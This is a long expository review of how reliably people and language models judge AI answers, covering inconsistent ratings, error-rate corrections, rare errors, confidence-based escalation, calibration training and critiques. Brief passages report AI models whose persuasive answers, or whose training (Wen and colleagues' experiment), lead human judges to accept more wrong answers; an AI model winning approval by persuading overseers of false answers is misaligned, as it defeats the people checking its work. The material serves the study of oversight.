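These remedies all assume that judges have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a stable preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion or have just made one up. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale to the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

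In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the exchange was exactly the same but the rating had changed, and classed 25 of them (57%) as showing no real preference. That percentage does not apply to ratings in general, because they examined only inconsistent ratings.

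In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent judges tended to give lower ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The remaining judges were more consistent, but not necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether leaving out inconsistent judges produces better reward models.

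Asking judges to explain their choices may not reveal the problem. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People reported the switch only 9% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that a judge had a firm reason for a choice, though some people may have noticed the switch without objecting. Since the switch came after they had chosen, it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

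This problem is probably less serious when judges decide whether a factual claim is true, because the right verdict doesn't depend on what they prefer. Much RLHF data records which of two answers a judge thought was better overall. A judge with no firm view may choose the answer that sounds more confident, and the reward model will be trained on that choice like any other.

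## How far can human scores of AI answers be trusted?

Developers also use people's verdicts to evaluate AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. If human judges make mistakes without noticing, their scores reflect their own errors as well as the system's.

### Correcting a score for the judges' errors

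The reader of the 100 chatbot answers, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of false ones, approves 81% of a model's answers when only 70% are right. Rearranging the formula for approval rates from the comparison of Models A and B gives a correction:

true accuracy = (observed acceptance − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

For the reader, the formula gives (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for cases where a language model is the judge, and the algebra is the same for people.

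Under the same formula, a model that was always wrong would score 60% with this reader and one that was always right would score 90%, so ten points of real improvement add only three points to the raw score. The raw score is too high for any model that is right less than about 86% of the time, and too low for any model above that.

To use the correction, a developer has to measure the reader's two acceptance rates on answers already known to be correct or false. Lee and colleagues show how much uncertainty this adds. Apart from small adjustments, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is

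√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f),

where p is the observed acceptance over n answers, θ is the corrected accuracy, t and f are the true and false acceptance rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known correct and known false answers. Suppose experts supply 100 of each. Even if the reader then scores an unlimited number of the model's answers, the corrected accuracy is 70% give or take about 17 points. If the experts had simply judged 200 of the model's answers themselves, the margin would have been about 6 points.

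With a judge this weak, the experts' labels are therefore more useful on their own. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge who is equally good with correct and false answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat using the same expert labels directly. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although one was on AlpacaEval.

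The correctness of the known answers also has to be established by some means other than the judgment being tested. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. If the people who label the known answers fall for the same persuasive mistakes as the judges, the corrected figure estimates how many answers those people would approve, which may be far from the number that are right.

### When the acceptance rates change

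If a judge accepts correct and false answers at the same rate, the formula divides by zero, because the judge's verdicts contain no information about accuracy. When the two rates are close, a small error in either one has a large effect on the result.

The rates at which judges accept correct and false answers can also differ from one model to another. The persuasive Model B in the earlier example was right 60% of the time, and judges approved 91% of its answers. Correcting that score with the judges' rates for Model A gives (0.91 − 0.60) / 0.30, or 103%. A developer would notice that this figure is impossible, but the effect of a smaller difference in rates would be harder to notice. If more polished wording made judges accept 5 percentage points more of both correct and false answers, a model that was right 70% of the time would have a believable corrected score of 87%.

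Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a language model was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when judging one model than when judging another. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. The share of correct answers it accepted exceeded the share of incorrect answers it accepted by only 9 percentage points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen.

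| Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction, and the narrow interval made the wrong answer look certain. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the accuracy of a labelled sample of each model's answers and adjusts it using the judge's other verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

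In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human judges accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, so using their error rates from before training to estimate the trained model's accuracy would have badly overstated it. Longer explanations also raise people's ratings, so a developer who compares a terse model with a wordy one on human ratings alone may be measuring how long their explanations are.

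A label saying who wrote a text can change how people score it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. These flawed comments averaged 3.35 among people who were told that a human had written them, 2.53 among people who were told that an AI had, and 2.40 among people who were told nothing. Sound comments scored about 3.84 whatever the label, so the "human" label raised scores only for the flawed comments.

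The bias can go the other way. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes a study in which teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. A judge's rates therefore apply only to answers presented the same way as those used to measure the rates.

People who use the correction often have to assume that error rates measured in a checked sample also apply to the data they are correcting. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which an automatic classifier had sorted into similar and dissimilar. In a checked sample, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls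 the assumption that the error rates applied to those pairs "plausible but untested".

### When few answers are false

Suppose only 2% of a model's answers are false. A judge who accepts every answer with 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the false ones. The reader of the 100 answers would catch 40% of the false ones but would judge only 89% of all answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, this reader would reject 106, of which only 8 would be false.

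Human scores also become a poor measure of progress. If the developer cut the model's error rate from 2% to 1%, the reader's approval rate would rise from 89.4% to 89.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 160,000 ratings of each model. At the 2% error rate, a random sample of 500 answers would also contain only about ten false ones from which to measure the false acceptance rate.

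People may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

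Majority votes, which usually correct individual mistakes, made this one worse. If three people each recognise a cancerous cell with probability 0.489, the chance that at least two of them do so is

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.484.

Adding more voters lowers it further. The students knew how many cells were cancerous, so leaning towards "healthy" was a sensible way to be right as often as possible, but it works badly for finding cancer or any rare error that does much more harm when missed than a false alarm does.

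Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app for labelling medical images. In every condition, 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. These cells were mixed with practice cells, for which users learned the right answer. When 20% of the practice cells were cancerous, users missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells they were labelling. They missed fewer but raised more false alarms when half of the practice cells were cancerous.

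Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula can work even when the known answers include a different share of false ones from the real material, provided the judge treats each kind of answer the same way in both. The DiagnosUs users did not do this. Someone tested on a set that is half false may be more suspicious than in everyday work, and so accept fewer answers, both true and false, than they usually would. The test would then underestimate how often they accept each kind, and both errors make the corrected accuracy too high.

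Averaging and adjusting probabilities worked better than counting votes. When 20% of the practice cells were cancerous, groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users gave probabilities. Epping and colleagues used the practice cells to adjust each person's probabilities and then the group averages. These groups missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Adjusting the group averages was essential because they had been systematically too low.

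The blood cell results may not apply to chatbot answers, and experiments on checking AI work usually include many more errors than current models make. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the fallacy study, half of the comments were flawed.

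*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives weak evidence that vigilance can fade quickly. In the study, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite containing a defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that the checks had missed when the task came straight after one that failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

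Less checking can be reasonable when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts after being told how often they contained errors. Looking up a line took 3 minutes and an error that got through wasted 10 hours, so checking every line saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and the reviewer switched from one to the other near that rate. It fixed the error in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, and the errors it missed were in lines it hadn't looked up.

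A reviewer who has stopped looking, even for sensible reasons, still approves everything, so the approvals no longer measure accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that because people disproportionately miss rare errors, checking very accurate output can take more resources than checking worse output. It also points out that a higher volume of work can increase harm even when error rates fall. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

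When real errors are scarce, researchers can test judges by planting some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Planting errors gives a miss rate without a long wait for natural ones, but Litvak did not count false alarms, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Planting many errors may also change how alert human judges are, as the DiagnosUs result suggests.

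### Sending doubtful judgments to an expert

If experts can't check every judgment, they can recheck the ones the judge was least sure about. Suppose a judge has made 100 judgments, 25 of them wrong, and an expert who is always right has time to recheck 30. How much this helps depends on how many of the 25 errors are among those 30.

| The judge's confidence | Errors among the 30 | Accuracy afterwards |
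|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to accuracy | 7.5 | 82.5% |
| Like that of the reader of the 100 answers | 9 | 84% |
| Type-2 ROC area of 0.61 | about 10 | about 85% |
| 60% of errors among the 30 least confident | 15 | 90% |

The reader was 75% sure of each of 50 judgments, and 15 were wrong, so any 30 of them contain 9 errors on average. Fernandes and colleagues found the area of 0.61 for people solving logic problems without AI. If confidence follows bell curves, the area would have to be about 0.78 for the 30 to include 60% of the errors. That is well above the values reported for people judging faces, voices or their own logic answers. Using human confidence to choose what to escalate is therefore usually only slightly better than choosing at random.

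In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. If only work rated 3 or lower had been sent to an expert, the expert would have received only 9 of the 43 unfixed defects.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, and the difference also appeared when the researchers compared each person's two tasks. Participants also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes, versus 5.8 for those they missed), but they presumably spent some of that time fixing them.

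A system's accuracy doesn't show how much expert review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

When errors are rare, escalation takes more expert reviews for each error found. In the table's best case, the expert finds one error for every two judgments reviewed. If only 20 of 1,000 judgments are wrong, and the expert reviews the 300 least confident and again catches 60% of the errors, that is 12 errors, or one for every 25 reviews. The other 8 are among the 700 more confident judgments that nobody rechecks, so estimating how many errors remain requires checking a random sample of those too.

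### What agreement between judges shows

Researchers often report how often judges agree as a sign that their ratings are reliable. Suppose two people with the reader's acceptance rates independently judge the 100 answers, 70 of which are correct. They agree on about 73 answers, and each is right on 75. Two people who accept every answer agree on all 100, but each is right on only 70.

Some agreement is also due to chance. Since each of the first two judges accepts 81% of answers, they would agree on about 69% even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The two judges agree on 73% of answers, so their kappa is (0.730 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa still doesn't measure accuracy, because two judges who accept the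 same false answers can have a high kappa.

Disagreement is more informative when a question has a right answer, because one of the two judges must be wrong. The 27 disagreements mean the pair made at least 27 errors. They actually made about 50, because both were sometimes wrong on the same question. Counting disagreements therefore gives a minimum number of errors, but a low count doesn't show that judges make few errors.

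Judges who miss different things can be more useful together than judges who agree. Litvak's best reviewing system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together caught 93. Every system missed the other seven, so on those they agreed perfectly and were wrong. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Combining every system's objections would also include all their false alarms, which could be numerous.

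When people disagree about which answer is better, none of them is necessarily wrong. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that qualified judges often disagree because they interpret evidence differently or have different values. A majority label treats an 80–20 split like a unanimous vote. The team trained model judges to predict the split itself, for example by rewarding a prediction p with 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if one particular judge preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. On average, this reward is highest when p equals the true share of people who prefer the second answer. For one small model, the average squared error of its predictions fell from 0.126 to 0.076. But the training votes came from Gemini playing various characters, so the model learned to predict disagreement among those characters more than among people.

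### Do model judges know their own errors better?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge AI answers because the models are cheaper. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five "decision models" judged 9,852 items for hallucinations. Decision models return a probability for each possible verdict and write no text.

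| Judge | Judgments with confidence of 0.9 or more | Share of the judge's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 88% | 69% |
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 47% |
| clef | 25% | 10% |

If an expert rechecked only the 12% of judgments on which gpt-6-sol was less than 90% confident, 69% of its errors would remain. On average, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. Its confidence still helped locate errors, since that 12% contained 31% of them, about two and a half times as many as a random selection of the same size would. Most of the errors occurred at 90% confidence or higher mainly because 88% of its judgments were that confident.

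Across the five decision models, the average type-2 ROC area ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. These averages are higher than those for people, but the tasks were different and may have been easier. The models' confidence was least reliable for answers that broke the user's instructions.

Liu and colleagues also tested having the most accurate decision model pass its least confident judgments to a second model, which could pass some to a third. For three of the five kinds of hallucination, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hallucinated and clean answers) by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model. On those three, the combination matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. The combination did not improve balanced accuracy on answers that contradicted themselves, and raised it by only 0.7 points on answers that broke instructions.

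Model judges' scores need the same correction as people's. At detecting answers that conflicted with a source text, gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx had almost identical balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, but pplx accepted 96.8% of clean answers and 31.5% of hallucinated ones, while gpt-6-sol accepted 71.2% and 5.9%. If 70% of a model's answers were clean, pplx would score the model at 77% and gpt-6-sol would score it at 52%, and correcting for each judge's acceptance rates would change both scores to 70%.

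Models also share people's tendency to be most overconfident on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems and mostly underconfident on easier science questions. When judging prewritten answers, about half of them false, they overestimated the probability that the answers were correct. A model that is well calibrated when it answers easy questions may therefore be overconfident when it judges answers.

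In the fallacy study, Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were more confident than people. Their average confidence ranged from about 4.0 to 4.7 out of 5, while people averaged 3.86 on flawed comments and 3.90 on sound ones. Neither people nor models were much less confident about the flawed comments. This alone doesn't show that their confidence failed to track their errors, because a judge can be rightly confident that a comment is flawed.

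Author labels barely affected the models' ratings, which is an advantage over people. But people who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than flawed ones, a wider gap than Gemini's (1.2), GPT-5.2's (0.7) or Claude's (0.7). Hiding the author from human judges may therefore help as much as replacing them with models. People's ratings were more easily swayed by hasty generalisations, and models' ratings by appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues suggest using people and models together, but the two rated the comments separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well a mixed team would do.

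## What makes people better judges of their own accuracy?

Training can make someone look better at spotting false answers without teaching them which answers are false. Suppose a course only makes the reader of the 100 chatbot answers more suspicious, removing their lean towards "true". They would catch about 21 of the 30 false answers instead of 12, but their overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%. The course would still look successful in a trial that counted only the false answers caught.

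Lower confidence can look like progress in the same way. If the reader learned to say 80% where they used to say 95%, and 70% where they used to say 75%, they would be perfectly calibrated. But they would still be more confident in the same judgments as before, so their type-2 ROC area would stay at 0.57, and an expert with time to recheck 30 of their judgments would find no more errors. A useful trial therefore reports results for true and false items separately, and shows whether confidence has become more informative or just lower.

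### Learning from results

The oldest method is outcome feedback, in which people say how sure they are, find out whether they were right, and adjust. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) distinguishes this from performance feedback, which tells people how they are doing overall (that they are overconfident, for example), and from environmental feedback, which is information about the subject itself. For example, a doctor might learn that pneumonia often comes with a high fever.

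In the classic experiment, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated their confidence in each answer. After every session, the researchers went through a graph of each person's confidence and accuracy with them. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Because they improved so quickly, participants probably learned to adjust the numbers they reported rather than to notice their own errors, which would take much longer. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some tasks.

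Stone and Opel tested whether performance feedback and teaching about the subject have different effects on people judging works of art. Feedback reduced overconfidence but did not make people better at assigning higher probabilities to true cases than to false ones. Teaching people about art did improve this ability, but it also made them more overconfident. Tips on spotting fakes or false news also teach people about the subject, so they too could raise confidence more than accuracy.

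Calibration can also improve simply because a task has become easier. Stone and Opel describe an earlier experiment in which people learned to tell European handwriting from American. Trained people were better calibrated than untrained people, but they also got more answers right (71% versus 51%). People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the researchers did not conclude that the training had improved calibration as a skill.

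Even a little feedback can lower confidence. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an experiment in which people answered 35 questions. Half of them learned the answers to the first five, on which people had done about as well as they would have by guessing. That half was then less overconfident on the other 30.

Feedback doesn't always make people better judges of their own accuracy. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared 34 residents who received feedback with 35 who did not. Over 12 cases, the feedback group's confidence matched their accuracy no better than the other group's. Average confidence in wrong diagnoses was almost the same (5.1 with feedback and 5.3 without), while average confidence in correct diagnoses was 5.9 with feedback and 6.5 without. The feedback seems mainly to have made residents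 doubt correct diagnoses, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

*A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* found that manipulated feedback also changed people's confidence, but not their accuracy or speed. The effect carried over when people trained on letters were tested on coloured dots, or the reverse. This is a problem for anyone learning from everyday use of a chatbot, because they mostly learn about the errors that somebody noticed.

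Complete feedback is not always enough either. Viewers in Hashmi and colleagues' experiment learned the right answer after every video but stayed overconfident.

### Paying for honest confidence

Payment can encourage people to report their confidence honestly. The Brier score provides a simple way to do this. Suppose a judge receives

$10 × (1 − (f − o)²)

for each verdict, where f is the confidence they report and o is 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. A judge who believes they have a 70% chance of being right can expect the following:

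| Confidence reported | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

Judges earn the most on average by reporting honestly. If a judge's real chance of being right is p, reporting f instead costs them an average of $10 × (f − p)², which is zero only when f equals p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The programming payments in Wen and colleagues' study were not proper, because a judge who was only guessing would earn the most by claiming certainty. Under the Brier payment, the same judge would expect $5 for claiming certainty and $7.50 for reporting 50%.

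The incentive against small exaggerations is weak, since saying 80% instead of 70% costs this judge only 10 cents on average. The calculation also assumes that judges care only about their average pay, but someone who dislikes risk may report a figure closer to 50%. Most importantly, a scoring rule can only reward people for reporting what they believe. Judges who are 95% sure of a wrong verdict will still report 95%, and they need feedback to learn that verdicts they feel this sure of are often wrong.

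*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* used a rule of this kind to measure progress. The difficulty of a visual task adjusted automatically to keep people's performance steady. The 29 people who trained their confidence judgments then scored higher, while the scores of 32 people in a comparison group fell. Skill at the task (d') did not change in either group, so the trained group's improvement must have come from how they used the confidence scale. However, the score rewards both calibration and sensitivity, so it doesn't show by itself which improved.

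Short training may also help outside the laboratory. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The study was exploratory, and football forecasters have an advantage over most people who check AI answers because they soon learn the result of every game.

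### Thinking again about an answer

People can correct some of their overconfidence without feedback. Trent Cash and Danny Oppenheimer (2025) asked people and four chatbots to estimate their performance before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions, predicting football results and identifying sketches. Both people and chatbots expected to do better than they did, but only people seemed able to revise their estimates, according to Bittel in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Cash gives the example of someone who predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15 and afterwards guesses they got 16.

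If anything, the chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had identified about 14.

The human result fits Moore and Healy's explanation that people combine their expectations with their impression of how the task went. Asking judges to estimate their accuracy after a batch of work instead of before it may therefore give better estimates. But a better estimate of how many verdicts were right doesn't show which ones to recheck, and it may still be far too high, as it was for people solving logic problems in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments.

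Courses in calibration often teach people to question each answer. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. It took three to four hours and combined feedback with two exercises:

- In an "equivalent bet", people imagine choosing between a bet on their own answer and a game with a known chance of winning. Someone who claims to be 90% sure but would prefer a game with a 90% chance is less sure than they claim.
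- In a "premortem", people assume that their answer is wrong and think of plausible reasons why.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. For some questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. For other questions, they judged whether a statement was true, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo, and said how sure they were. On these questions, they were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it.

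Lowering confidence improved the analysts' calibration where they had been overconfident and worsened it where they had not. Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident rather than better at monitoring their own judgments. All 70 analysts took the course, so the study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously make people less sure of true-or-false answers.

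Kelly and Mandel cite some studies in which training people to reflect on their thinking improved calibration and others in which it made little difference. They also report little evidence that encouraging people to consider alternatives to their best guess helps.

A more specific kind of reflection is to answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, as the trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' tournament did. The person can then compare the two answers. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 58% of the questions, and the AI will be wrong on about 7% of those. When they disagree, the AI will be wrong about 14% of the time. This is twice as often as when they agree, but the AI is still much more likely to be right than the person.

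People who checked only the answers where they disagreed with the AI would check 42% of the answers and find 60% of its errors. Those who read the AI's answer first and adopt it lose this clue. Answering first helps people who look something up when they disagree, but those who assume they are right would do worse than if they accepted every AI answer.

### Training people to spot AI faces

The best evidence here that training can improve both skill and confidence comes from a study of AI-made faces. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with 45 people at the Australian National University. According to Yildirim, the training had six blocks of 96 tasks. Participants saw faces labelled as real or AI-made and rated their symmetry, proportionality, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability.

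AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Dawel, Mah and colleagues explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that people can judge these qualities reliably but often draw the wrong conclusion from them, for example by taking an odd-looking face for an AI one. The researchers did not tell participants what each quality indicated, so participants had to learn this from the labelled examples.

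The researchers then tested participants on faces that had not appeared in the training. In one test, people had to pick the AI face from a set of three, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. They could not have improved just by becoming more suspicious, because every set contained exactly one AI face. All 45 participants improved. A control study in which people repeated the test ruled out practice as the explanation, and a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results. The training worked just as well online.

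Dawel and colleagues report that people's confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. Participants also became faster and more confident in their correct judgments. Some of this improvement probably follows from their greater skill. If all of it does, they would become overconfident again as soon as a new generator made faces they couldn't spot.

All the faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3. Dawel and colleagues have no evidence yet that the method works with other generators, and they warn that the clues may change. They also don't know how long the benefit lasts.

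DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute course that explains the clues directly, provides more evidence about how long the benefits of training last. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people and faces from the older StyleGAN2. Trained people did better than chance, while untrained people did worse. People who took a shortened version of the course still did better than chance 20 days later. Tina Seabrooke says in the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) that trained people caught more AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so the training did not just make them more sceptical.

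The DISCERN-AI course teaches people to ignore smooth skin, the clue that helped Ivory and colleagues' participants spot faces made by Adobe Firefly. Someone who took the course would ignore a useful clue when judging Firefly faces, and the training could also make them more confident.

### Why pointing out flaws is less reliable

Other courses teach people to look for rendering errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five minutes of such training on typical people and super-recognisers. One group took the tests with training and a separate group took them without it.

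| | AI faces caught | d' | Picked the AI face from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Typical people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

With training, typical people caught 20 percentage points more of the AI faces, but this only took them from below chance to about chance. They also became more willing to call any face fake. The reported averages imply that they mistook roughly 46% of the real faces for AI without training and 51% with it. For super-recognisers, this share hardly changed, so nearly all of their improvement came from telling real and AI faces apart better. After training, only super-recognisers could reasonably put some trust in their own judgments of these faces.

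*A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) also measured confidence. The researchers gave 237 Americans two training sessions and tested them before, between and after the sessions. Some participants studied rendering errors, some saw AI faces beside the real faces they were said to be based on, and some did both. Half of the faces in each test were real.

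| | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI faces identified | 52.0% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Real faces identified | 64.0% | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Confidence on AI faces | 77.1% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Confidence on real faces | 80.4% | 79.6% | 80.1% |

Training made people better at telling AI faces from real ones, raising d' from about 0.4 to 0.7 by the final test, but it also made them more likely to answer "fake". Their "fake" verdicts were right 59% of the time before training and 62% afterwards, while their "real" verdicts improved more, from 57% to 65%. Confidence rose by almost 9 points for AI faces and stayed the same for real ones, so people became much surer of their "fake" verdicts even though these had become only slightly more reliable.

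This comparison is rough because the confidence averages seem to cover only faces that people identified correctly. Chen and colleagues also had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the change.

Training pushed people towards answering "fake" most strongly when they studied only rendering errors. Those in this group who had done well at the start identified 75.8% of real faces before training, 62.1% after one session and 53.7% after two. Some decline is expected among people picked for a high first score, but high scorers in the other two groups declined much less, possibly because their training included real faces. People who see only flawed fakes learn what flaws look like, but not how often real photographs seem to have them.

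All the AI faces in this training came from StyleGAN3, but half of those in the tests came from StyleGAN2. Before training, people called about 36% of the StyleGAN2 faces fake, the same rate as for real faces, so they couldn't tell the two apart. After two sessions, they called about 57% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 43% of the real faces fake. Some skill had carried over, but much of the apparent gain came from people becoming more likely to call any face fake.

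Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people judged faces and learned after each one whether they were correct. Their accuracy did not improve over time despite this feedback, although people who had first seen examples of rendering errors scored about 10% higher.

### Help from another AI

Software can sometimes use the same clues better than people can. The University of Southampton reports that computer models trained on the DISCERN-AI clues were 94% accurate, better than the human trainees. A person with such a tool mainly needs to know how far to trust it, and its reliability can change without warning. Dawel and colleagues note that converting an image to another file type is enough to fool some detectors.

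Another model can write a critique of a written answer for the judge to read. In a related method called debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Both methods assume that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding it. The programmers who caught faulty assertions had usually worked through an example on which the code failed, and a critique can supply such an example. Debate also gives the judge an opposing argument, which was missing when a single persuasive chatbot talked the students into wrong answers.

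Critiques can be wrong too. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of false answers and 30% of correct ones. Among the reader's 100 answers, it would object to 24 false ones and 21 correct ones. A reader who rejected only those 45 answers would catch twice as many false answers as before, but would judge only 73 answers correctly, compared with 75 without help.

If the reader recognised half of the mistaken objections and never dismissed a valid one, the number of answers judged correctly would rise to about 83. But a reader who wanted to believe the answers might also dismiss half of the valid objections, and would then judge only about 71 correctly. The critic would have made this reader less accurate, even though the reader had considered every objection and might feel surer as a result.
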